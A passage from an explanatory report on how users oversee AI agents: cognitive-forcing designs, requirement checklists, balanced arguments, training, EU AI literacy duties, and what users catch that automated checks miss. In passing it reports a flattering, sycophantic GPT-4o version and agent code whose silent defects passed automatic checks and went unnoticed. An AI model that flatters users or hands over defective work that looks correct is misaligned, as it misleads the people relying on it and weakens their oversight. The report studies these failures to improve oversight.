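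Having users reason first is a stronger measure. Researchers call designs that make people think before accepting an answer "cognitive forcing". Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced over-reliance, but note that forced engagement can leave users less satisfied. It also defeats much of the assistant's purpose, since hardly anyone wants to work out the aquarium prices before asking an agent to do it. Users' own answers are also less useful when they know little about the subject.

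An easier version is to decide in advance what a correct result must include, such as two adults, two children of particular ages and four visits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three designs on twelve people, including a similar one that listed the task's requirements. Participants found the most errors with this display and liked it best, while a flowchart of the agent's process did worst on both measures. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable, so a display built around the process showed them more of what had misled them.

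Arguments on both sides are easy to produce, but they give the user more to read. With the exam problems, adding the other side made people more cautious about right answers as well as wrong ones. Presenting both sides is more promising for a decision the user can judge from experience, such as whether to take a job in another city, than for a calculation the user can't follow.

Training has the weakest evidence. Ryser and colleagues found that 82% of the people they surveyed already knew that language models make things up, and about half said that their experiences with false statements hadn't changed their trust. This doesn't rule out training in a specific habit, such as opening the cart before paying, which would be easy to teach and test. EU law used to require companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but since July 2026 it has only required them to take measures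 to support that understanding. This duty already applies, unlike those in Article 14 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

### What users catch that automated checks miss

Despite these failures, users may not be able to leave oversight to software. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that users will have to keep reviewing agents' work even as models improve, because users' ideas of a correct result are partly personal and change along the way. One participant asked for a list of all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, noticed an error in the result and decided it was acceptable. An automated check against the original request would have marked the result wrong.

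Users can also catch problems that nobody wrote a check for. Every silent defect in the programming experiment had passed the automatic checks, so only the participants were left to catch them, and they often didn't. The experts who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o likewise noticed something that no test covered. Ordinary users know their own purposes best, and only they can tell whether a polite letter to a landlord has given away the point they wanted to make.

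Adding a person doesn't guarantee a better result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which agents did better when people could step in, but they also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It makes sense to leave users the questions that only they can answer. In the pizza order, software could have compared the log with the cart, but only the customer knew whether they wanted garlic puffs.
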